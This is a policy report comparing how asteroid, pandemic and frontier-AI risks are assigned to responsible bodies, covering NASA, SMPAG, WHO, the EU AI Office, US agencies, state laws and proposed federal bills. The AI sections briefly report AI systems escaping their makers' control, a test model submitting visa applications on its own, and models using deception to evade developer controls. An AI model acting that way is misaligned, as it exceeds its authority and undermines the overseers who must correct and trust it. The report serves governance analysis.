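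Many cheap and uncontroversial ideas never become offices. Planning how to feed the country after a supereruption would cost little, and probably no group would lobby against it, yet nobody seems to have that job. Low cost isn't essential either, as the billions spent on the Year 2000 computer fault show.

### Comparing the hazards

The table compares the five hazards. "Present" means the cause was clearly in place before the result in the top row or, for supereruptions, by late 2026. "Disputed" means the cause fits only partly or the evidence is unclear.

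| Possible cause | Asteroid impact | Pandemics | Year 2000 fault | Space weather | Supereruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Result** | NASA office, 2016 | White House office, 2022 | Temporary council, 1998 | Coordinator named in law, 2020 | No owner for global effects |
| Disaster | Disputed | Present | Absent | Disputed | Absent |
| Near miss or distant spectacle | Present | Present | Absent | Disputed | Absent |
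| Experts made it measurable | Present | Disputed | Present | Present | Disputed |
| Legislator wrote a duty into law | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Disputed |
| Critical audit | Present | Present | Present | Disputed | Absent |
| Able and willing agency | Disputed | Disputed | Absent | Present | Disputed |
| Low cost, no organized opponent | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Present | Present |

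Some of these marks are judgement calls. The Chelyabinsk meteor exploded after the asteroid office was designed but before it was created. The solar storm that blacked out Quebec in 1989 could count as either a small disaster or a warning of a larger one. The 2022 law on catastrophic risks covers supervolcanoes, but it only requires the government to assess them and plan for survival. The pandemic office was cheap and had support from both parties, but the policies it would coordinate were bitterly divisive.

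No single cause is present for every hazard that has an owner or coordinator and absent for supereruptions. A critical audit comes closest, but it may partly be a sign that the government already took the hazard seriously enough to examine its own performance.

The table cannot show which cause mattered most. Seven causes, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and there are only five cases. The cases are not fully independent either, since the same Congress passed the laws on pandemics and catastrophic risks within a week of each other. All five come from the United States, where Congress can impose a duty that the president did not ask for. A country where ministers control the legislature might follow a different route.

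Another problem is that asteroids and pandemics are in the comparison because they got owners. Successful campaigns leave behind hearings, laws and official histories. Other hazards may have had worried experts, a near miss and a keen legislator but never got an owner, and left few documents. Supereruptions are only one such failure, and a comparison with 20 failures might make some of these causes look much less important.

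The order of events is better evidence than the table. It can rule out a supposed cause that came after its effect, though it can't prove that one event caused another. Chelyabinsk can't have given NASA the idea for its office, because the idea came before the meteor.

### What keeps an office staffed

Once an office exists, its funding has to be decided again every year. Dreier, who heads space policy at the Planetary Society, compared the White House's budget requests for the asteroid search with the reasons NASA gave for them. The request rose from $3.8 million to $20.8 million for fiscal year 2011, though NASA received only $7.8 million that year and got the full increase in 2012. The request then doubled for 2014, to $40.5 million. Both times, NASA justified the increase partly by its plans for astronauts to explore an asteroid.

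Dreier reports that the White House had settled on the figure for the 2014 increase before the Chelyabinsk explosion, which suggests that the explosion did not cause it. The explosion may have helped NASA keep the money, though. According to The Space Review, the government expected the budget to fall back to $20.5 million in 2015, but the request for that year was $40 million. NASA was also still planning to capture an asteroid for astronauts to visit, which could explain the larger request just as well.

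The garbage can model describes these increases well, because the asteroid search was a solution that had become attached to a second problem, where to send astronauts. Dreier (2023) concludes in *The Space Advocate* that "saving humanity wasn't enough" and that planetary defence needed a short-term use to win funding.

Local interests also helped. Congress began funding DART, the mission that later struck an asteroid, in fiscal year 2017, two years before NASA formally proposed it. The Maryland laboratory that managed DART was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission of its own to follow it. Dreier thinks this probably explains Congress's sudden interest, although he infers the motive from the timing. In 2019, DART accounted for $98 million of the $157 million that NASA spent on planetary defence.

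In fiscal year 2018 NASA also made planetary defence a major programme with its own budget line, as its advisers had urged in 2010. NEO Surveyor, which had failed to win selection in NASA's competition for planetary science missions, moved ahead only after planetary defence had its own funding.

None of this produced many staff. Spacecraft and telescopes support jobs at laboratories, universities and contractors, which then have a reason to lobby for the next project. An extra official at headquarters brings few such allies. That may be why planetary defence spending grew so much while the office still had one full-time civil servant in 2025. NASA OIG adds that the office operates without some of the formal requirements that apply to ordinary programme offices, which makes it more flexible but less able to argue for resources.

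The White House pandemic office had a more extreme form of this weakness. It had no laboratories, contracts or grants of its own, so hardly anyone outside government would lose money if it lost its staff. The health department's preparedness organization, by contrast, buys vaccines and drugs, and their manufacturers have an interest in its survival.

Covid-19 persuaded Congress to create the White House office, but it may also have made the office harder to keep, because the next administration associated the office with policies it rejected.

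A new disaster can also weaken the owner of a different hazard. In a summary of his later work, Birkland writes that the government's focus shifted to terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He believes this shift contributed to the decline in disaster management that Hurricane Katrina revealed four years later.

Apophis will be visible to the naked eye when it passes the Earth in 2029. If the Planetary Society's two lines are right, the flyby should lead to new plans or laws but little funding, unless NASA has found another use for asteroid missions by then. NEO Surveyor should already be in space, and unless another mission follows it, fewer laboratories and contractors will have a reason to defend the office's budget.

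## Who is responsible for these risks between countries

An asteroid headed for Earth would threaten some countries and spare others, and trying to deflect it could change which ones. NASA answers to the American president and Congress, so people elsewhere could not question or vote out the officials who chose where to push it. Pandemics and AI raise the same difficulty, because a virus can spread from a country with poor disease surveillance to one with good hospitals, and people in one country can misuse an AI model that a company released in another. No world legislature exists to assign responsibility for these risks, so governments have to agree on who does what or act alone.

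### Two groups for asteroids

In 2013 the UN General Assembly endorsed two groups to deal with dangerous asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network finds and tracks them and warns governments. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) works out what spacecraft might do about them.

The warning network, IAWN, is a collaboration of organizations and individual astronomers. It had 81 members in October 2025, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), and an official from NASA's planetary defence office coordinated it. It uses the same warning threshold as NASA, a 1% chance of impact by an object larger than 10 metres. When IAWN issues a warning, the UN's space office informs every member state. It first did so in January 2025, for the asteroid 2024 YR4.

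SMPAG is a group of space agencies, with 20 members since Spain's agency joined in October 2025. Its threshold is higher, at an object larger than 50 metres with more than a 1% chance of impact within 50 years (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025). When an asteroid passes that threshold, the group starts to assess possible missions and proposes them to governments.

Governments keep all the real decisions. Under SMPAG's terms of reference (2019), the group makes recommendations by consensus, its members pay their own costs, and joining creates no obligations. Byers, Boley and Hook (2023), in *Planetary Defence Decision Tree*, point out that one member could therefore block a recommendation to governments. They also see an advantage in the group's informality, because agencies from countries that distrust each other can talk without committing anyone.

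SMPAG has made slow progress on the hardest questions. In October 2025, 12 years after the UN endorsed the group, its plan for responding to a credible threat was still a draft. The Romanian space agency had supplied one-page updates on the criteria for aiming a deflection, which the chair was to take further. SMPAG thinks its exercises with imaginary asteroids have superseded much of this paperwork. That is probably true of the engineering, but an exercise can't settle which country should bear a risk.

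### Who would decide where an asteroid falls

Before astronomers know exactly where an asteroid will hit, they can usually draw a line across the Earth's surface that the impact point must lie on. Pushing the asteroid moves the impact point along this line. A strong enough push moves it off the end, so the asteroid misses the Earth, but a weaker push only moves the impact elsewhere on the line, perhaps to a country that was never in danger.

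Byers and colleagues examine a hypothetical asteroid from a 2023 conference exercise. Moving its impact point east was the shorter way to make it miss Earth, but the path crossed several countries that were otherwise safe, and a deflection that partly failed could have hit large populations in south-eastern Africa. Moving the impact point west meant shifting it more than twice as far, across the Atlantic, the south-central United States and north-western Mexico, but fewer people lived along that path.

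Governments might disagree about which mission to choose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the eastward mission had a 10% chance of falling short and killing 1 million people, and the westward one a 20% chance of falling short and killing 200,000. Expected deaths would be 100,000 for the eastward mission and 40,000 for the westward one. But the westward mission would endanger Americans whom the asteroid would otherwise have missed, and the United States might well be the country launching the spacecraft.

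SMPAG (2021) summarizes its legal experts' views on international law, which do not represent those of governments. The experts concluded that a state must try to protect its own people as far as its resources allow, but has no obligation to help other states in any particular way. If a state launches a spacecraft that diverts an asteroid from one country to another, the 1972 Liability Convention would ordinarily make that state pay for the damage, even if it took every reasonable precaution. The victims might still face a dispute over whether the spacecraft caused the damage, because it would only have changed the asteroid's path.

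A government that does nothing about an asteroid is in a safer legal position than one that tries to deflect it. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) describes the moral version of this argument, in which a state that fails to intervene did not send the asteroid, but a state that moves it is to blame for where it lands. Livermore found a similar bias towards inaction in American law.

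Only the UN Security Council could bind every country to a decision. It could declare the asteroid a threat to peace, take control of the response and require states to cooperate. It can also act quickly, as when it passed a resolution the day after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto its decisions. If one of them did, the General Assembly could recommend a mission but could not require one.

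The Council's approval would matter most for a nuclear explosion, which might be the only way to stop a large asteroid found late. SMPAG's legal experts believe that the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits any nuclear explosion in space, though a state might be able to plead necessity. Kendal and colleagues consider the treaty slightly less restrictive, because its purpose was to keep radioactivity out of the human environment and a deflection would take place far from Earth.

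If the permanent members disagreed, the decision would in practice fall to whichever country had a suitable spacecraft and was willing to use it. Byers and colleagues ask whether a country in the asteroid's new path would respond with protests and sanctions, or with a missile strike on the launch site.

### The World Health Organization and pandemics

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, comes closer to being responsible for pandemics. Its International Health Regulations legally bind 196 countries, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. Governments must notify WHO of serious outbreaks and maintain the ability to detect and respond to them. WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency and recommend measures, but countries do not have to follow them.

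In 2024 WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations to add a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. The amended text (reproduced by the Council of the EU) also defines a national authority that each country names or creates to coordinate its work under the regulations. International rules can thus encourage governments to make a domestic body responsible, at least for coordination. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*, such amendments take effect automatically for every country that does not reject them, whereas a new treaty binds only the countries that join it.

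WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a new treaty, on 20 May 2025. The text (WHO, 2025) requires each country that joins to write plans for preventing, preparing for and responding to pandemics, and to maintain or increase its funding "as necessary", subject to its own laws and available resources. A conference of these countries would review how the treaty was working every five years. A separate mechanism would help them carry it out, but it could only make non-binding recommendations and could not punish anyone. The treaty expressly denies WHO's staff any power to impose lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans.

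In late 2026 no country could yet sign the pandemic treaty. Negotiators first had to finish an annex on how countries would share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, as well as the resulting vaccines and treatments. The treaty cannot take effect without the annex, according to The Star's *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026). On 22 May 2026 WHO's members gave the negotiators another year.

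*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival proposals from a group of African countries and the European Union. Both would use binding contracts, but they differ on where to keep pathogen samples and data, and on when recipients would start to owe something in return. After two weeks of talks in November, a Brazilian ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments were still aiming to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The treaty then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

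The United States will probably not be among them. It completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, after stopping its funding and recalling its staff, according to the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). It now prefers to make agreements directly with other countries. Health Policy Watch counts about 15 of these, mostly with African countries and worth an estimated $16 billion. They may pay for a lot of disease control, but Georgetown law professor Lawrence Gostin doubts that they can replace WHO as a source of information. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he ridiculed the idea that countries facing high American tariffs would send their data to Washington.

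WHO cut its core budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Internal documents showed that it had lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had in early 2025. The American withdrawal and cuts by other donors both contributed to these losses.

In September the director-general denied that WHO was in crisis and said there would be no new wave of cuts, RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026) reports. China now owes the largest membership dues, but its voluntary donations were still low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 China promised an extra $500 million over five years. Newtalk reported 17 months later that no record of a payment had been found.

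### Rules, tests and declarations for AI

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey written in 2019, found that no international law directly governed the development of highly capable AI, and called this the most neglected area of international AI law. Since then the European Union has gained real power over developers, while most other efforts have produced research or promises.

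The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act of 2024. The rules apply to any developer that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers must document how their models work and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the Office. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

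Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the European market. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers make the Office much stronger than SMPAG or WHO, but only within Europe. It could keep a model from European customers but could not shut it down in California. The Act also excludes AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

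Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has no comparable powers. It is part of the science department, and its researchers test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers give it access to their models by agreement. It is not a regulator, so it cannot demand access, fine a company or block a release. Its position is much like the Met Office's on solar storms.

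The UN has concentrated on establishing the facts. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They may not prescribe policies, and military AI is outside their remit.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot force them to do it, and the pandemic treaty is a discouraging precedent. WHO's members set up a body to negotiate that treaty in 2021, during a pandemic, and were still arguing over its annex five years later.

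Smaller groups can move faster but may agree on less. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

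The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Duty | Authority | Money | Who can demand answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid groups | Warn governments and recommend missions | None over governments | Members pay their own costs | Nobody in particular, though SMPAG briefs a UN committee |
| WHO under its health regulations | Receive reports of outbreaks and declare emergencies | Recommendations only | $4.2 billion for all its core work in 2026–27 | Its member states |
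| Pandemic Agreement, not yet in force | Countries would plan and cooperate | None for WHO over national policy | Whatever countries find feasible | A conference of member countries |
| EU AI Office | Enforce the rules on general-purpose models | Binding within the European market | The European Commission's budget | The Commission, the European Parliament and EU courts |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Test models and research safeguards | None over developers | The British government's budget | Ministers and the British Parliament |
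| UN scientific panel | Summarize the evidence | None | UN support | The General Assembly |

### Several bodies or one

Having several bodies protects the work if one country leaves or refuses to cooperate. WHO shows the risk of relying on one organization with one dominant donor. Byers and colleagues argue that SMPAG could continue as an informal group without one or two of its members. A small test came in October 2025, when the group met a week into a US government shutdown. NASA contributed only recorded presentations, but the other agencies still chose a chair for the next two years and admitted Spain.

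That is encouraging, though hardly a test of an emergency response. The asteroid groups also depend on the United States more than their long membership lists suggest. NASA pays for much of the search, and a NASA official coordinates the warning network. Rhodes and Kemp thought the technical work functioned well but warned that it might be hard to sustain if a major partner withdrew.

Their wider survey supports the opposite case. They found global catastrophic risks divided among bodies with different members and mandates, and no central body with the power to coordinate responses or look out for new dangers. For example, Kendal and colleagues write that when the public wanted to know who would act on the asteroid 2024 YR4, it saw "a plan to make a plan". They add that, according to SMPAG's own work plan, no nation seems willing to take responsibility for planetary defence.

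Weak organizations can be as much of a problem as overlapping ones. Rhodes and Kemp report that the organization overseeing the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff, an annual budget of around €70 million and a system of inspections. Biological weapons could cause a pandemic, but the treaty banning them had three support staff and no inspections. Merging its staff with WHO's would not have given anyone the right to inspect laboratories.

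Overlap does little harm when the job is to gather information. Two teams calculating the same asteroid's orbit can catch each other's mistakes, and British testers might find a danger in an AI model that European testers missed. Overlap becomes a serious weakness when somebody has to impose a loss, such as shifting the risk of an impact onto a country that was safe or banning a profitable model. Kendal and colleagues propose a partly binding agreement on asteroids that would settle some obligations in advance and leave the details of each case to negotiation. Governments could do the same for AI by keeping several testers and agreeing beforehand on who acts when the testers find something dangerous. Under the arrangements of late 2026, the EU could withdraw a dangerous model from its own market while people elsewhere went on using it.

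## Who is responsible for catastrophic AI risk in the United States

As of December 2026, several American bodies deal with some part of the catastrophic risk from frontier AI, but none meets all five conditions of ownership. A small centre in the Commerce Department tests models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. The department has other ways to block a release, but they depend on export laws that Congress wrote for a different purpose. A White House task force has until February 2027 to say what the federal government is responsible for, and members of Congress have written three bills that would create an AI regulator.

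### A testing centre with three names

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a science agency that develops measurement methods. No statute created the institute, and it had no power over companies. Leading AI developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's testing guidelines.

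Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but kept the institute. That June his administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Transformer, *The moratorium fight continues*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, considers the change more than cosmetic because the emphasis moved from safety towards standards and innovation. By November 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

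The centre has therefore survived a change of president, while the White House pandemic office survived only on paper. But because the centre was created without Congress, an administration can also change its purpose without Congress, and the new administration did so within five months of taking office.

The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. NASA's asteroid office had more than 13 times as much in fiscal year 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, so the centre has about $2 million a year to examine each one.

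The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and his departure was confirmed on 20 July. The head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director, so Congress still has someone to question about the centre, though that person also has a much larger agency to run.

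Around the same time, the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre might test, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. ABC News contrasts the centre with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. The centre can test AI systems if their developers give it access. Unless it publishes the results, outsiders cannot tell what it has found or whether anyone has acted on it.

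In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so it is hard to know how much has changed in practice. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

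Both outcomes are possible, and a president who cared about the subject could do a lot for a $10 million office. But the move would weaken the fourth condition, that someone must answer for failure. The Commerce Department has an inspector general and the Executive Office of the President does not, so an auditor could see less of the work as it moved to the White House.

### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

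For more than a year the second Trump administration had little interest in catastrophic risk from AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that officials spent months dismissing national security concerns and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. He writes that this changed in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities.

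In early June, Trump signed an executive order on access to new AI models. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, says the order asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Participation is voluntary, and Stanciuc calls the order "slimmed-down". According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the government could get access up to 30 days before release, and the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

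On 12 June, within two weeks of the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The title of a Lawfare piece calls the result licensing in practice, though no law requires a developer to have a licence to release a model.

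The power behind the withdrawal came from export controls, not from the June order or the testing centre. These controls rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department administers through its Bureau of Industry and Security. The department can require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad, and sharing technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. A company that has customers in many countries and employs foreign engineers may find it impractical to keep a model running under a licence requirement, even for Americans.

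The episode is the best evidence so far that the federal government can take a frontier model off the market, but it is weaker evidence that anyone is responsible for the risk. Congress designed export controls to keep technology away from foreign rivals, and the officials who administer them have no duty to ask whether a model might escape its developer's control or help an American build a biological weapon. The controls also do little to restrict a model that a company uses only internally, with American staff. If the main danger came from a company using AI systems to build better ones, export officials might have no transaction to license.

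It is also hard to hold anyone accountable for these decisions. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its framework for testing models. A company can guess from the June withdrawal that refusing a request might have bad consequences, but Congress and the public cannot tell what makes a model too dangerous to release.

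### The September order and the company accord

After alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, the White House published a second executive order and an agreement with AI companies on 29 September. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them on that occasion.

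Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under the accord, which their chief executives signed. He has called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and not legally binding. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

The Federal Trade Commission may be able to enforce some of AI companies' promises about catastrophic risk indirectly, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers and has treated broken privacy promises as deception. But it would have to show that a promise had misled the company's customers, and it would usually be acting after the promise was broken, which is a poor way to manage a hazard when the first failure could be the worst.

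### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials. Its members include the vice president, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Within 120 days it must produce a report that sets out the risks and opportunities of AI and determines the federal government's responsibilities.

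That assignment addresses the central problem, which is that advanced AI had no obvious default agency when Livermore wrote in 2022. A report that named an agency would give the hazard an owner by executive decision, as Clinton's order did for the Year 2000 computer fault. Merely describing the work of existing agencies would change little.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, and this started the 120 days, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The report is therefore due by 12 February 2027. Four officials lead the work:

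- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair. He also runs a working group on the September accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.
- Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence and a vice chair, is building a system for companies to report incidents to the government. It should give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
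- Andrew Ferguson is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.
- Scott Kupor is a former venture capitalist.

The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers to write a report on risk. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last topic is the closest any federal assignment has come to naming loss of control over AI as a subject for the government, but the advisers only have to study it.

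The choice of leaders suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a national security issue. This has advantages, because intelligence and defence officials can handle secrets that companies would not want to publish, and they are used to planning for events that have never happened. But the Defense Department is also a customer for AI. Under Britain's guidance for lead departments, owning a risk must not compromise a regulator's independence, and the same concern applies to an official who collects reports of failures from companies whose products his department wants to use.

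The leaders have so far relied on stern warnings. After their first case, in which a test model at Anthropic had submitted visa applications, they told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." Stan, citing Bloomberg, writes that the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, likewise report that the meeting resulted in a study and an instruction to set up incident reporting.

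By early December the task force was demanding more of frontier developers, giving them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer Weekly. This is much faster than any legislature has moved. But a presidential task force cannot itself fine a company that misses the deadline. The White House could threaten to use export controls again or to withhold government contracts, and after June the threat would be credible.

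Auditors also need a standard to audit against. NASA's inspector general had the 2005 target for the asteroid search, but there is no comparable federal standard for how safe a frontier model must be. An auditor hired by 31 December would have to compare a company's conduct with the accord, state law or the company's own safety policy. The audit could still reveal broken promises, but a company might pass easily because it had promised little.

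### What the states require

States have filled part of the gap, over the federal government's objections. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a consensus is forming around laws that require developers to write and publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will assess and control dangerous abilities.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was an early example. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices, protects employees who report dangers, and creates a channel for reporting serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025).

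New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois went further with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported the bill's passage in the spring.

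These duties carry penalties, but they mostly concern information, and the laws' definitions limit what developers have to report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that in California and New York a "catastrophic risk" must involve death, injury or damage from a single incident, which excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents. The two states' definitions of a reportable incident generally require actual harm, though they also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. State officials might therefore never learn of a near miss that hurt nobody and involved no deception, even though near misses may be the only warning of a rare catastrophe.

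In November, California officials proposed going beyond reporting, with emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the legislature agreed, California would have a stronger claim to be responsible for catastrophic AI risk than any federal agency had in late 2026.

### Duty in one place, authority in another

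The table judges the main bodies by the five conditions as they stood in early December 2026.

| Body | Named duty | Authority over developers | Money and staff | Who answers for failure | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | To test models, but not to reduce the danger | None | $10 million a year | An acting director with another job | Has outlasted one change of president, with new names and a new emphasis |
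| Commerce Department's export officials | To control exports | Strong, but only where there is an export | An established bureau | The commerce secretary, for exports | Rests on a statute |
| Super Intelligence Force | To report on AI and define the government's responsibility | None of its own | Led by officials with other jobs | Clayton, to the president | Main report due in February 2027 |
| State agencies | To receive reports and enforce disclosure | Penalties for breaking state rules | State budgets | Governors and attorneys general | Rests on state statutes |

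No row in the table is strong in every column. The officials who can stop a model are not responsible for catastrophic risk and do not study it. The homeland security secretary must assess such risks under the 2022 law on global catastrophes but has no authority over developers.

Responsibility for catastrophic AI risk is therefore closer to fragmented than to absent, which is an improvement on 2022. All the federal bodies answer to the president, so a determined president could coordinate them for a while by telling export officials to act on what the testers find. Something like this may have happened in June. But no law requires the testers to send the next commerce secretary a report, or requires the secretary to read one.

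### Three bills for a regulator

Three bills before Congress in late 2026 would give the Commerce Department both responsibility for catastrophic AI risk and the authority to act on it. Each would create a regulator there, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

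On 4 June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have stopped states from enforcing many of their own AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock considered the bill's rules on frontier AI the best yet proposed at the federal level, but thought its limits on states were so broad that it would do more harm than good.

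On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The LessWrong forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

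The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, as introduced, would provide for federal oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later training that substantially modifies them. That threshold is ten times the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The bill would place the heaviest duties on the developers that, together with their affiliates, spent the most on AI over the previous 36 months. These duties include publishing descriptions of models, managing risks, hiring independent auditors and reporting incidents.

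Measuring companies by what they spend is practical because a regulator can check accounts more easily than it can judge how dangerous a new model is. The sponsors also wanted to spare small companies, according to the Office of Congressman Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. But a small company could build a dangerous model cheaply if training became more efficient.

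The July bill was still meant to replace differing state rules with a single national one. In November Trahan released a revised version that sets minimum federal rules and lets states adopt stricter ones. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

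The other two bills are more recent. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft text followed on 2 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to another release from Targeted News Service.

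| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | SAFE AI Act, draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Government staff inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| Control over release | The government can block a dangerous model | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | No release without approval |
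| Most distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | Limits on the pace of development | A full licensing system |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a model would be released unless an official noticed the danger in time and was willing to defend a decision to block it. The MONITOR Act would instead require a licence, so a model would stay off the market until an official approved it. Companies would then have strong reason to press for an answer, and an overworked regulator might approve models it had barely examined. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. It would at least put the practice into a law that companies and Congress could read.

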